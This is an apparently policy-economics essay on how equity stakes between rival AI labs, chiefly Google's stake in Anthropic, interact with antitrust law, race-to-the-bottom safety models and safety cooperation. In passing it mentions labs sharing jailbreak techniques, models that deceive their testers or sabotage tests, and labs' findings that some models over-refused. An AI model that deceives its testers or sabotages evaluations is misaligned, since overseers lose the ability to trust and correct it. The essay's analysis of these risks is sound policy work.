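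Board seats create another problem because Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies, unless they compete only slightly. The government does not have to prove harm to competition, and it argues that a company also breaks the rule by sending different people to represent it on competing boards. If an Amazon executive joined Anthropic's board, Amazon would have to show that its Nova models barely competed with Anthropic's Claude.

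In a January 2025 filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the FTC and the Justice Department extended this reasoning to board observers. They argued that a competitor cannot get around the ban by sending an observer, who sees the same confidential papers as a director. The filing is not a court ruling, but it would make most lawyers wary of asking for an observer seat.

### The proposal to make Google sell its stake

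In November 2024 the US Justice Department tried to get a court order forcing Google to sell its holdings in AI companies that might compete with search, including Anthropic. The federal judge in the case, Amit Mehta, had ruled that August that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search. People were starting to ask chatbots questions they used to type into Google, and the department did not want Google to own part of its likely challengers.

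Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower its value and make it harder to raise money. In March 2025 the department withdrew the demand, citing possible unintended consequences for AI, and asked only for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. The judge did not order Google to sell any AI holdings when he decided on remedies that September.

A sale would have left Anthropic dependent on Google's chips while removing Google's financial reason not to exploit that dependence. Google would also have stopped profiting from the success of a rival to its own products. Google has since raised its investment to about $33 billion, some 13 times the publicly reported total the FTC listed in January 2025.

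### Why a safety veto can look like control

The features that keep a stake out of legal trouble also limit what its holder can do about safety. For example, if Google had the right to delay any Claude model that failed a test for dangerous hacking skills, that would be strong evidence of material influence in the UK, because a launch date is part of a company's commercial policy. In the US, an investor with that right could hardly claim to be passive.

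Asking for information is also difficult. Google might want the results of safety tests on an unreleased Anthropic model, but those results would also reveal what the model can do and perhaps how soon it will go on sale. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to withhold them, and competition law gives Google's lawyers a reason not to request them.

But competition law does not forbid these rights. Material influence only allows the CMA to review a deal, and the CMA can block the deal if it finds a substantial loss of competition. Microsoft has had a high degree of influence over OpenAI for years without having to sell its shares. According to the FTC, after Microsoft gave up its observer seat, a company spokesperson promised regular meetings on subjects including safety and security.

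A cloud provider can also ask for safety information as a seller of the lab's models, because sellers have good reason to ask whether their products are safe. To protect the lab's secrets, an independent tester could see the full results and tell the provider only whether the model had passed. Competition law makes safety powers riskier and slower to negotiate, but it does not fully explain why investors have so few of them. Another possible reason is that investors did not want them.

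### What competing labs can tell each other

A company that exchanges information with a competitor, whether or not it is a shareholder, has to consider Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Future prices, product plans and computing capacity are the riskiest subjects. If two labs each know that the other will release nothing before June, both can postpone a price cut. An investor that passes such details between two labs can create the same problem. This matters for Amazon and Microsoft because each owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

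The American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* cites the government's case against Agri Stats, a company that collected data from meat producers. The government accused it of circulating sensitive information that helped the producers raise prices and cut output, and the case ended in a settlement. A company can therefore face legal action for running an information exchange even if it sells none of the products involved.

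Sharing information about security flaws and accidents is easier to defend. If OpenAI finds a jailbreak that also works on Claude, it can describe the technique to Anthropic without mentioning prices, customers or launch dates. The warning helps Anthropic protect its users and gives neither lab a reason to compete less. Sharing a report that a model deceived its testers is similarly defensible, as long as the labs leave out unnecessary commercial details.

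In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies were unlikely to break competition law by sharing information about cybersecurity threats, if the sharing was properly designed. Congress exempted such sharing from competition law in 2015, but let the exemption lapse for several weeks in late 2025. These measures fit information about software vulnerabilities well, but it is less clear that they cover information about a model that lies to its developers or sabotages a test.

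Broader guidance has become scarcer. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they considered outdated, according to the American Action Forum. They had already withdrawn healthcare policy statements that described some information exchanges they would not normally challenge (DLA Piper, 2026). Companies in other industries had also relied on those statements. But the statements' best-known protection was for surveys of prices and costs that used data at least three months old, so it would have been little help to a lab sharing an urgent warning about a jailbreak.

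In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should cover, and the FTC listed information and data sharing among the possible topics. CEI, a free-market think tank, asked for explicit protection for cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. Comments closed in April. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether existing law was enough.

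In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). In July, Senators Banks and Schiff had proposed a bill that would create a narrow antitrust exemption for labs that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senators also tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

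An agreement to slow down is much harder to defend than a shared warning, because it limits what customers can buy. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a lawsuit filed in September that accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. The labs could reply that the delay makes the product safer, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. In that case, a society of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that competition itself was dangerous because it would lead to cheap, unsafe engineering.

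Some AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", implying that the companies want to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that the labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. He is probably right about warnings and shared research, but a private agreement on release dates would carry serious legal risk.

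A minority stake does not give two labs more freedom to make such an agreement. US courts treat a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary as a single business, which cannot illegally conspire with itself. Google can therefore discuss launch dates freely with its own lab, Google DeepMind. But Google owns only 13.4 percent of Anthropic, so the same conversation with Anthropic could be used as evidence in court.

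## How a share in a rival changes the incentive to race

Google owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic, which gives it a reason to race less hard. If Anthropic is first to build a very powerful AI system, Google's stake gains value, so Google loses less by coming second than it would without the shares. Google should then be less willing to cut corners to come first. It can decide on its own to slow down, but its stake would not protect it legally if it agreed on launch dates with Anthropic.

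How much a share in a rival changes a company's incentive to race depends on how much the loser would keep without that share. Other effects of the same investment can outweigh this change.

### Safety, speed and enmity

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

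A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also takes on extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. With *n* teams, the two effects balance when

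*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

If *µ* is 1, two teams with an enmity of 1 each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, the chance is 80 percent. Lowering the two teams' enmity to 0.75 reduces the chance to 33 percent. A higher *µ* also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

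Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. They don't discuss shareholdings, but a shareholding fits easily into their model.

### What a stake does to the cost of losing

If the winner of a race takes the whole prize, the loser's enmity is 1. A loser that owns a fraction *a* of the winner receives *a* of the prize, so its enmity falls to 1 − *a*. Google's 13.4 percent stake in Anthropic would lower its enmity toward Anthropic from 1 to 0.866.

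In a simple example, two equally matched companies compete for a prize of $100 billion, and the first owns a fraction *a* of the second. The first company could skip a safety step, which would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent but add a probability *d* of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. As a fraction of the prize, keeping the step is worth 0.5 + 0.5*a* to the first company, and skipping it is worth (1 − *d*)(0.6 + 0.4*a*). It skips the step if the second amount is larger.

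| Stake in the rival | Expected value if it keeps the step | Expected value if it skips the step and no disaster follows | Highest chance of disaster it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50.0 billion | $60.0 billion | 16.7% |
| 13.4% | $56.7 billion | $65.4 billion | 13.2% |
| 27% | $63.5 billion | $70.8 billion | 10.3% |
| 50% | $75.0 billion | $80.0 billion | 6.3% |

The 13.4 and 27 percent rows use Google's stake in Anthropic and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. They are illustrations, not estimates of the risks these companies would take. People outside the two companies gain nothing when one of them skips the step, because that only changes who wins the prize. They would not want to accept any added risk, while a company with a 27 percent stake would still accept a one in ten chance of disaster.

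The example exaggerates how much a company loses by losing the race, since Google would still have a large business if Anthropic won. Suppose the loser keeps a business worth half as much as the winner's, and a disaster would destroy both. A company with no stake in its rival would then accept only a 6.3 percent chance of disaster, and a 13.4 percent stake would lower this to 4.8 percent. Keeping a valuable business after losing therefore restrains a company much more than a stake of Google's size does. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the Armstrong model to study another way of narrowing the gap between winning and losing, in which companies promise in advance to share any enormous profits from AI.

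### Why a one-way stake restrains only its holder

Anthropic owns no comparable part of Google, so it gets nothing if Google wins the race, and its enmity is still 1. If skipping the safety step in the example adds a 15 percent chance of disaster, Google keeps the step because it accepts at most 13.2 percent, while Anthropic accepts up to 16.7 percent and skips it.

A cross-holding would restrain both companies. If Anthropic also owned 13.4 percent of Google, neither would skip the step. Each company's value would then depend partly on the other's, which in turn depends partly on its own. Shelegia and Spiegel (2024), in *Horizontal Partial Cross Ownership and Innovation*, give the formula. If Google owns a fraction *a* of Anthropic, and Anthropic owns a fraction *b* of Google, then

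Google's value = (Google's own profit + *a* × Anthropic's own profit) / (1 − *ab*).

If Anthropic also owned shares in Google, the circular ownership would multiply Google's payoff from every choice by the same factor, so Google's best choice would stay the same. Those shares would reduce only Anthropic's incentive to race.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a two-player game that shows why it can matter to restrain both sides. Players who both develop AI safely earn 59 points each on average. If one switches to unsafe development, that player earns 121.6 points unless a disaster strikes, and the other earns 5.4. Mutual safety is therefore stable only if the unsafe player faces at least a 51.5 percent chance of disaster.

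If each player owned 13.4 percent of the other, mutual safety would be stable when the chance of disaster was about 45.6 percent or higher. If only one player held such a stake, the threshold would stay at 51.5 percent, because the player without shares would gain as much as before from switching away from safety.

A one-way stake can still affect the company that owns no shares, because each company responds to what it expects the other to do. In the version of Armstrong's model where nobody knows anyone's capability, two teams without shares face a 50 percent chance of disaster when *µ* is 1. If one team owns 13.4 percent of the other, the chance falls to about 45 percent. Some of this improvement comes from the team that owns no shares. Because its rival is more cautious, it is more likely to win, so it has more to lose from an accident of its own. If each team owns 13.4 percent of the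 other, the chance is about 42 percent.

If every team knows how capable the others are, the stake matters only when its holder is behind. The leader can be careful as long as the second-place team doesn't find it worthwhile to overtake by taking greater risks. With a lead of *Δ*, the leader's safety level is *Δ*/*e*, where *e* is the second-place team's enmity. Suppose Anthropic leads Google by 0.3. If Google owned no shares in Anthropic, Anthropic's safety level would be only 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. Google's 13.4 percent stake raises the safety level to about 0.35 and lowers the chance of disaster to 65 percent. If Google leads instead, its stake makes no difference, because Anthropic owns nothing in Google.

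Google's stake in Anthropic would be hard to turn into a cross-holding. Anthropic would have to buy shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company and a much larger firm than Anthropic, or persuade Alphabet to sell it part of Google DeepMind.

### When rivals can watch and respond

Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, but real labs can change speed when they see what a competitor is doing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Before a disaster, each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

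If the risk of disaster is low, the only equilibrium is for both companies to race. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, and the companies pace themselves, with the leader pausing once it is too far ahead of safety research. For risks in between, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the companies will race if each expects the other to.

Neither company in this model owns shares in the other, but a company with a stake in its rival would gain less from pulling ahead. Suppose a burst of progress would add $3 billion to Google's profits and take $2 billion from Anthropic's. With a 13.4 percent stake in Anthropic, Google would bear part of that loss, reducing its gain to about $2.7 billion. This small reduction would probably change Google's decision only if it was already nearly indifferent between racing and pausing.

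The two models differ on how information affects the race. Armstrong and his co-authors find that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, because a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress until they release a product, because a company can then build a larger lead before its rival can respond. The second result seems more relevant to labs that keep their strongest models private for months.

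The Federal Trade Commission found that investors can learn a lot about the labs they fund. But if the lab holds no stake in return, the investor gets most of the information. Google has less reason to fear being overtaken if it can see that Anthropic has slowed down, but Anthropic doesn't get similar information about Google DeepMind.

### Money, other labs and motives

Google's investment also helps Anthropic move faster, because it pays for chips and researchers. In the version of Armstrong's model where capabilities are known, this makes the race safer if Anthropic is ahead, because it widens Anthropic's lead. If Google is ahead, the investment makes the race more dangerous by narrowing Google's lead. For example, cutting that lead from 0.3 to 0.2 raises the chance of disaster from 70 to 80 percent. Google could have avoided this effect by buying the same stake from existing investors,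 because the money would not have gone to Anthropic.

A stake in one rival also gives the investor no reason to hold back against the others, and it doesn't change the rivals' own incentives. Suppose Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each have a one in three chance of winning, and skipping a safety step would raise Google's chance by ten percentage points, taken equally from the other two. Without any shares, Google would accept up to a 23.1 percent chance of disaster to skip the step. That is higher than in the two-company race, because Google now starts with a smaller chance of winning and so has less to lose. Its stake in Anthropic lowers the figure only to 19.8 percent, since half of the gain comes from OpenAI, in which it has no comparable stake. Anthropic and OpenAI would each still accept 23.1 percent.

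As with hold-ups, all these calculations assume that managers take into account the value of the company's stake in the rival. An executive who is paid for Gemini's success may not do so.

Enmity can also have sources other than money. Someone who thinks a rival would handle powerful AI badly has a reason to race that dividends from that rival can't remove. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could exceed 1, meaning a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory, but they leave this case out of their analysis.

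### How shareholdings soften competition

The race models assume a fixed prize. But economists who study shareholdings between competitors have found that a stake can also change the size of the prize, because the owner competes less hard for customers.

Reynolds and Snapp (1986), in *The competitive effects of partial equity interests and joint ventures*, showed that when companies each decide how much to produce, total output falls and prices rise as their stakes in competitors grow, even if the shares carry no say over the competitors' decisions. A company that owns part of a competitor has a reason to produce less because lower output also raises the price the competitor receives. Ghosh and Morita (2010), in *Partial Equity Ownership and Knowledge Transfer*, report that O'Brien and Salop also argued in 2000 that partial ownership can harm competition without giving the owner control.

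Shelegia and Spiegel apply this effect to research spending. Two companies, here Google and Anthropic, sell identical products that cost $10 to make, and each invests in an innovation that would reduce the cost to zero. If only Anthropic succeeds and Google owns no part of it, Anthropic can charge at most $10, because Google would undercut any higher price. If Google owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic, Anthropic can charge up to about $11.55 without being undercut. At that price, Google could earn $1.55 a unit by undercutting, the same amount it gets from its shares without selling anything.

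The stake therefore makes innovation more profitable for Anthropic and less attractive to Google, which would partly be taking profits from a company it owns a share of. The next table applies Shelegia and Spiegel's formulas to a simple case in which customers buy the same quantity at any of these prices. Each company can raise its chance of success by spending more, and guaranteeing success would cost as much as the prize would be worth if there were no shareholdings.

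| Shareholdings | Google's chance of innovating | Anthropic's chance of innovating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% |
| Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic | 25% | 43% |
| Each owns 13.4% of the other | 35% | 35% |

Google's one-way stake slows Google down but speeds Anthropic up. The chance that at least one of them succeeds rises from about 56 to 57 percent. Even a cross-holding doesn't slow the race here, because the larger prize outweighs each company's reluctance to hurt the other.

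This is a serious objection to using stakes to slow a race, but its strength depends on how the companies make money. If labs compete mainly on price, a stake that softens competition makes winning more valuable. If the first lab to build a very powerful system would dominate the market whatever its rivals charged, the stake can't add much to the prize, and the fixed-prize calculation is a better guide. Shelegia and Spiegel's model also leaves out the risk that extra research could cause a disaster.

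### Sharing knowledge with a rival

A stake might also give a company a reason to help a rival. In Ghosh and Morita's model, one company has knowledge that makes production cheaper, and it can pass this on to one of its two competitors. Doing so reduces its competitive advantage, but it receives part of the competitor's extra profit through its stake. It passes on the knowledge only if its stake is large enough, and the larger its advantage, the larger the stake has to be.

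Suppose the customer willing to pay the most would pay $100 more than the product normally costs to make. If the leader's cost is $10 lower than everyone else's, the paper's formulas imply that the leader must own about 43 percent of the competitor before it will share its knowledge. If its cost advantage exceeds $18.75, no minority stake is enough. Even a tiny advantage requires a stake of about 35 percent, which is more than Google owns of Anthropic or Microsoft owns of OpenAI.

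The published version of Ghosh and Morita's *Knowledge transfer and partial equity ownership* (2017) points out that the stake itself reduces the two partners' joint profit, because it leads other companies to act more aggressively. The partners gain overall only if the shared knowledge is worth more than this loss. If Google competed less hard to protect its Anthropic shares, OpenAI could try to win the customers that Google no longer fought for.

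Smaller stakes may work better in practice than the model implies. Ghosh and Morita cite Mowery and colleagues (1996) and Gomes-Casseres and colleagues (2006), who both found that equity increased the flow of knowledge between alliance partners, measured by how often companies cited each other's patents. But alliance partners often sell different products, so they have less to lose by sharing knowledge than two AI labs do.

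Safety knowledge could be easier to share. If a disaster at Anthropic would also hurt Google, Google benefits from telling Anthropic how to prevent it, even without a stake. Sharing is harder when a technique makes a model both safer and more useful to customers.

### Research that leaks to competitors

A company may spend too little on research if competitors can benefit by copying the results, which is another kind of spillover. Suppose Google could spend $100 million on a safety method that would be worth $90 million to Google and another $90 million to Anthropic. Google would lose $10 million if it had no stake in Anthropic. With a 13.4 percent stake, it would recover about $12 million through its shares, for a net gain of about $2 million.

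*Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy* (López and Vives, 2017) compares this benefit with the harm from weaker competition. In its model, all companies in an industry have equal stakes in each other or share the same investors. If spillovers are high, more overlap usually leads to more research and more output. If they are low, it leads to less of both. At intermediate levels, companies do more research but produce less, so customers may be worse off.

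Ideas spread quickly between AI labs as researchers change jobs and publish papers, which suggests that spillovers are high. Stakes between labs might therefore encourage more research. But the incentive would apply equally to research that makes models more powerful and research that makes them safer. If most of the extra research goes into capabilities, stakes between labs could speed up the race.

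### Evidence from companies with the same owners

Researchers have tested these theories mainly on common ownership, in which the same investors own part of several competitors. Large fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard hold shares in most big American companies. According to López and Vives, about 60 percent of American public companies in 2010 had an institutional investor that also had a large holding in another company in the same industry, up from under 10 percent in 1980.

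The best-known finding is an estimate by Azar and colleagues that common ownership made airline tickets about 10 percent more expensive on the average American route. Other economists have since disputed that estimate.

Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2024), in *Innovation*, provide the most relevant evidence on research. They compared how much American public companies' ownership overlapped with how much the companies spent on research and patented. They used patents to measure how similar two companies' technologies were, and sales to measure how directly their products competed. Common ownership had no clear effect on innovation on average, but the link was more positive between companies with similar technologies and more negative between companies with competing products. A one-standard-deviation increase in common ownership went with more innovation for about half the companies and less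 for the other half.

This fits the theory well but gives no clear prediction for AI labs, which use similar technology and also sell competing products. The study's example of such a pair is IBM and Apple. They scored 0.64 for technological similarity, against an average of 0.038 for all companies, and 0.65 for product similarity, against an average of 0.015. IBM and Intel were just as close in technology but hardly competed, so the theory predicts more clearly that common ownership would encourage innovation in their case.

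These patterns don't show that common ownership caused the differences. For a better test, Antón and colleagues used BlackRock's takeover of the fund manager BGI, which changed who owned many companies for reasons unrelated to those companies' research. They found limited evidence that common ownership increased patents where technologies were similar, but no such effect on research spending. They also found no robust evidence that it reduced innovation among companies with competing products.

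Other researchers have found conflicting results. He and Huang studied American public companies from 1980 to 2014 and found that those with common owners produced more patents for each dollar of research spending. Chiao and colleagues found that common ownership was associated with fewer patents and less research spending on average. Lewellen and Lowry, who used mergers between financial institutions to isolate the effect of common ownership, found no significant change in research or profits. The studies use different measures of common ownership and different groups of companies, which may explain part of the disagreement.

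A laboratory experiment by Benndorf and Odenkirchen (2021) comes closer to a cross-holding. Participants ran companies that sold identical products and owned equal, non-controlling shares in each other. Average prices rose with the size of the shareholdings, even when participants met a new opponent each time and could not build trust. This supports the idea that people compete less hard against a company they partly own. However, participants chose only prices, so the experiment did not test whether shareholdings make companies less willing to give up safety precautions.

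Amazon is a common owner of Anthropic and OpenAI and also competes with both. Most theories of common ownership assume that a company's managers act in the interests of its main shareholders. Amazon has no vote at Anthropic, so Anthropic's managers have little reason to care about the value of Amazon's OpenAI shares.

A common owner can also influence companies by deciding which of them to fund. Li and colleagues found that venture capital firms with stakes in several competing drug start-ups tended to hold back projects at the lagging ones, withhold funding from them and redirect their research. Amazon could do something similar without a vote if it gave one lab priority for new chips. That would reduce the number of serious competitors, which makes the race safer in most versions of Armstrong's model. But a lab that feared being cut off might take more risks to avoid falling behind.

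## Whether equity ties could support safety cooperation between rival labs

Safety cooperation means joint action by labs to reduce AI risk. Its most expensive form is slowing down AI development together. Sharing test results, warning each other of incidents and protecting the secrets they exchange cost rival labs much less. A non-voting stake can help with these tasks only to the extent that money is the obstacle.

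### What stops labs from cooperating

A lab that lets a rival test its models risks an embarrassing result and may reveal what its next product can do. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the risk of embarrassment in the summer of 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic found that o3, a model trained to reason before answering, was better aligned with safety goals than the Claude models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models often declined to answer when they might be wrong.

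OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated the safety of each other's models even though neither lab owned shares in the other. But all the models were already on sale, so the labs revealed little about future products, and they still distrusted each other. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools in the month the results came out, because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models. Even if OpenAI had owned 10 percent of Anthropic, it would have borne only a tenth of any harm this did to Anthropic, so the stake would not have given Anthropic much reason to trust OpenAI.

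Financial interests matter more when something goes wrong. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a nonprofit supported by the largest American AI developers, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company usually reports an incident to an authority within a set period. It thinks that confusing the two leads to rules too broad to act on or too narrow for proper oversight.

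Owning a stake in a rival could encourage a lab to warn it about safety problems. Suppose OpenAI would spend $1 million in staff time explaining a newly found jailbreak to Anthropic, and the warning would save Anthropic $50 million. If OpenAI owned 10 percent of Anthropic, its share of the saving would be $5 million. But labs already share such warnings without owning stakes in each other, probably because the warnings cost little and a rival may return the favour.

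A rival's stake in a lab does nothing to make the lab report its own failures, and may make the rival less willing to report them. If news that a model had deceived its testers would cut the lab's value by $10 billion, a rival with a 10 percent stake would lose $1 billion. The rival's engineers may be the outsiders best able to spot the problem, but their employer would have a financial reason not to disclose it.

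Protecting shared secrets depends mostly on trust, which labs find easiest when the threat comes from a third party. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing ways to detect companies that copy their models by training on the models' answers. A shareholder can also be tempted to copy a lab's model this way, as the Federal Trade Commission found with at least one of the large investors.

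A lab that agreed to slow down alongside its rivals would lose sales and have to trust them to slow down too, with no reliable way to check. A formal agreement would also risk breaking competition law. In July 2026, staff at several leading labs signed a letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), arguing that the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to set the pace of the whole frontier. An equity stake in a rival would offset a little of the lost profit, because a lab that fell behind would own part of the winner, but it would not let either lab see what the other was training.

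### Anthropic's conditions for slowing down

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic wrote in a blog post of 4 June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a way to decide what should happen next.

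On this view, a pause is worthwhile only if several well-resourced labs in several countries stop under the same conditions and each can confirm that the others have stopped. The labs also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

Anthropic's chief executive repeated the point that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which set out three steps. Anthropic committed on its own to the first, which is to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The second, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, "requires industry-wide coordination", and Amodei thought some forms of that coordination would need government support for legal reasons. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments.

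Anthropic does not apply the industry-wide condition to every safety measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slower progress. He also describes voluntary first steps Anthropic has taken toward the rules he wants for everyone. A share swap with one rival would not meet the condition, because the labs outside the swap could keep going.

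### Google and Anthropic as a test case

If shareholdings encourage safety cooperation, Google and Anthropic should cooperate more than labs with no such tie.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic do work together on safety, but nearly always in a larger group. Google DeepMind (2025) describes joint work with Anthropic on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer. OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute also took part. The safety discussions that OpenAI announced in September 2026 included all three labs. Anthropic's common scale for jailbreaks involves all three of its large investors, but each of them also sells Claude and has to deal with jailbreaks, which gives it a reason to take part besides its stake.

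The Frontier Model Forum offers a rough comparison between pairs of companies with and without a large investment linking them. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director's testimony to a US congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). When the members signed an agreement to share safety information in March 2025, a large investment linked only three of the 15 possible pairs: Google and Anthropic, Amazon and Anthropic, and Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement also covered the twelve pairs without such a link.

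According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement lets members tell each other about flaws such as jailbreaks, about attempts to steal or manipulate models, and about dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. By February 2026 they had exchanged all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum also planned to try sharing information with non-member AI companies. The Forum gave no breakdown by company, so Google might tell Anthropic more than it tells OpenAI, but no public evidence suggests that it does.

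Google and Anthropic have also differed on a public commitment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, but Google did not, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). That article reports ten companies and six countries as signatories, while Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies and nine governments and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

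Developers that signed the declaration promised to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. The commitment to cooperate is weaker, as signatories only recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents, including between AI companies, and agreed to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. The French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks effective enforcement.

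Google had joined a different commitment in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Nvidia took part in the White House meeting. Neither Meta nor xAI is known to own a large stake in the other labs, so this agreement is no better evidence that shareholdings matter.

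Google's stake in Anthropic, the closest existing case, offers no sign that equity adds to safety cooperation. The most intrusive exchange on record is still the 2025 testing between OpenAI and Anthropic, which held no shares in each other. Google and Anthropic have announced no comparable bilateral exchange, though they may share more in private. One pair of companies cannot settle the question, and because Google's stake is one-way, it gives Anthropic no reason to help Google.

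### Proposals to assist a rival or share the winnings

People have proposed other ways to reduce what a lab loses when a rival wins the race. The best known is OpenAI's "merge and assist" promise, in its 2018 charter, to help a rival that is closer to AGI if that rival is safety-conscious and shares OpenAI's values. The details would be worked out case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

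OpenAI's promise to join a rival project that is ahead and shares its values goes much further than a share swap, since OpenAI would stop competing. But OpenAI judges whether a rival shares its values, and it can easily decide that none does. Investors may also block the move, as Microsoft could with its veto. Giving OpenAI's owners shares in the project it joined could make the promise easier to keep, because they would have less reason to object.

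Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020. Before anyone knew which company would win, companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a threshold such as 1 percent of the world's economic output, or more than $1 trillion a year. Signing would cost a company almost nothing unless it made unprecedented profits. The money would benefit humanity broadly instead of going to the company's competitors.

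Giving away part of the prize does not necessarily make a company more careful. In the earlier race example, a company could skip a safety step to raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. With nothing else to lose, it would accept up to a 16.7 percent chance of disaster whether the prize was $100 billion or $50 billion, because halving the prize also halves what it would lose in a disaster. If it also had a $50 billion business that a disaster would destroy, halving the prize would lower the risk it accepts from 9.1 to 6.3 percent. The clause therefore restrains established companies more than start-ups with nothing else to lose, unless the start-ups' managers care about the people who would receive the money.

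Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the precipice*, proposed another approach in his 2025 paper *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. Private companies would build AGI under government rules, and investors around the world could buy their shares. Countries without a leading lab could then own part of what the labs built, which might make them less inclined to start a dangerous project of their own. The proposal would do less to restrain the labs, because the executives who decide how fast each lab moves may still care which one wins, even if a pension fund with shares in all of them does not.

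Hardly anyone has argued in writing for rival labs to swap shares. Bostrom wants wider ownership by investors, the windfall clause would give money to the public, and Armstrong and his co-authors suggest merging projects or sharing technology. No lab appears to have published terms for a swap. The case for a swap rests on economic models, so a worked example is the easiest way to judge it.

### A hypothetical share swap

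Suppose two labs, A and B, each have equity worth $500 billion. They exchange non-voting stakes of 10 percent, worth $50 billion each, which neither can sell for five years. They also sign a safety agreement that requires them to report serious incidents and to stop training any model that fails certain tests. If an independent assessor finds that one lab has broken the agreement, that lab forfeits its shares in the other.

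Labs with different valuations would exchange different percentages of their equity. At OpenAI's reported valuation of $852 billion and Anthropic's share price on 20 November 2026, 10 percent of OpenAI was worth about as much as 7 percent of Anthropic.

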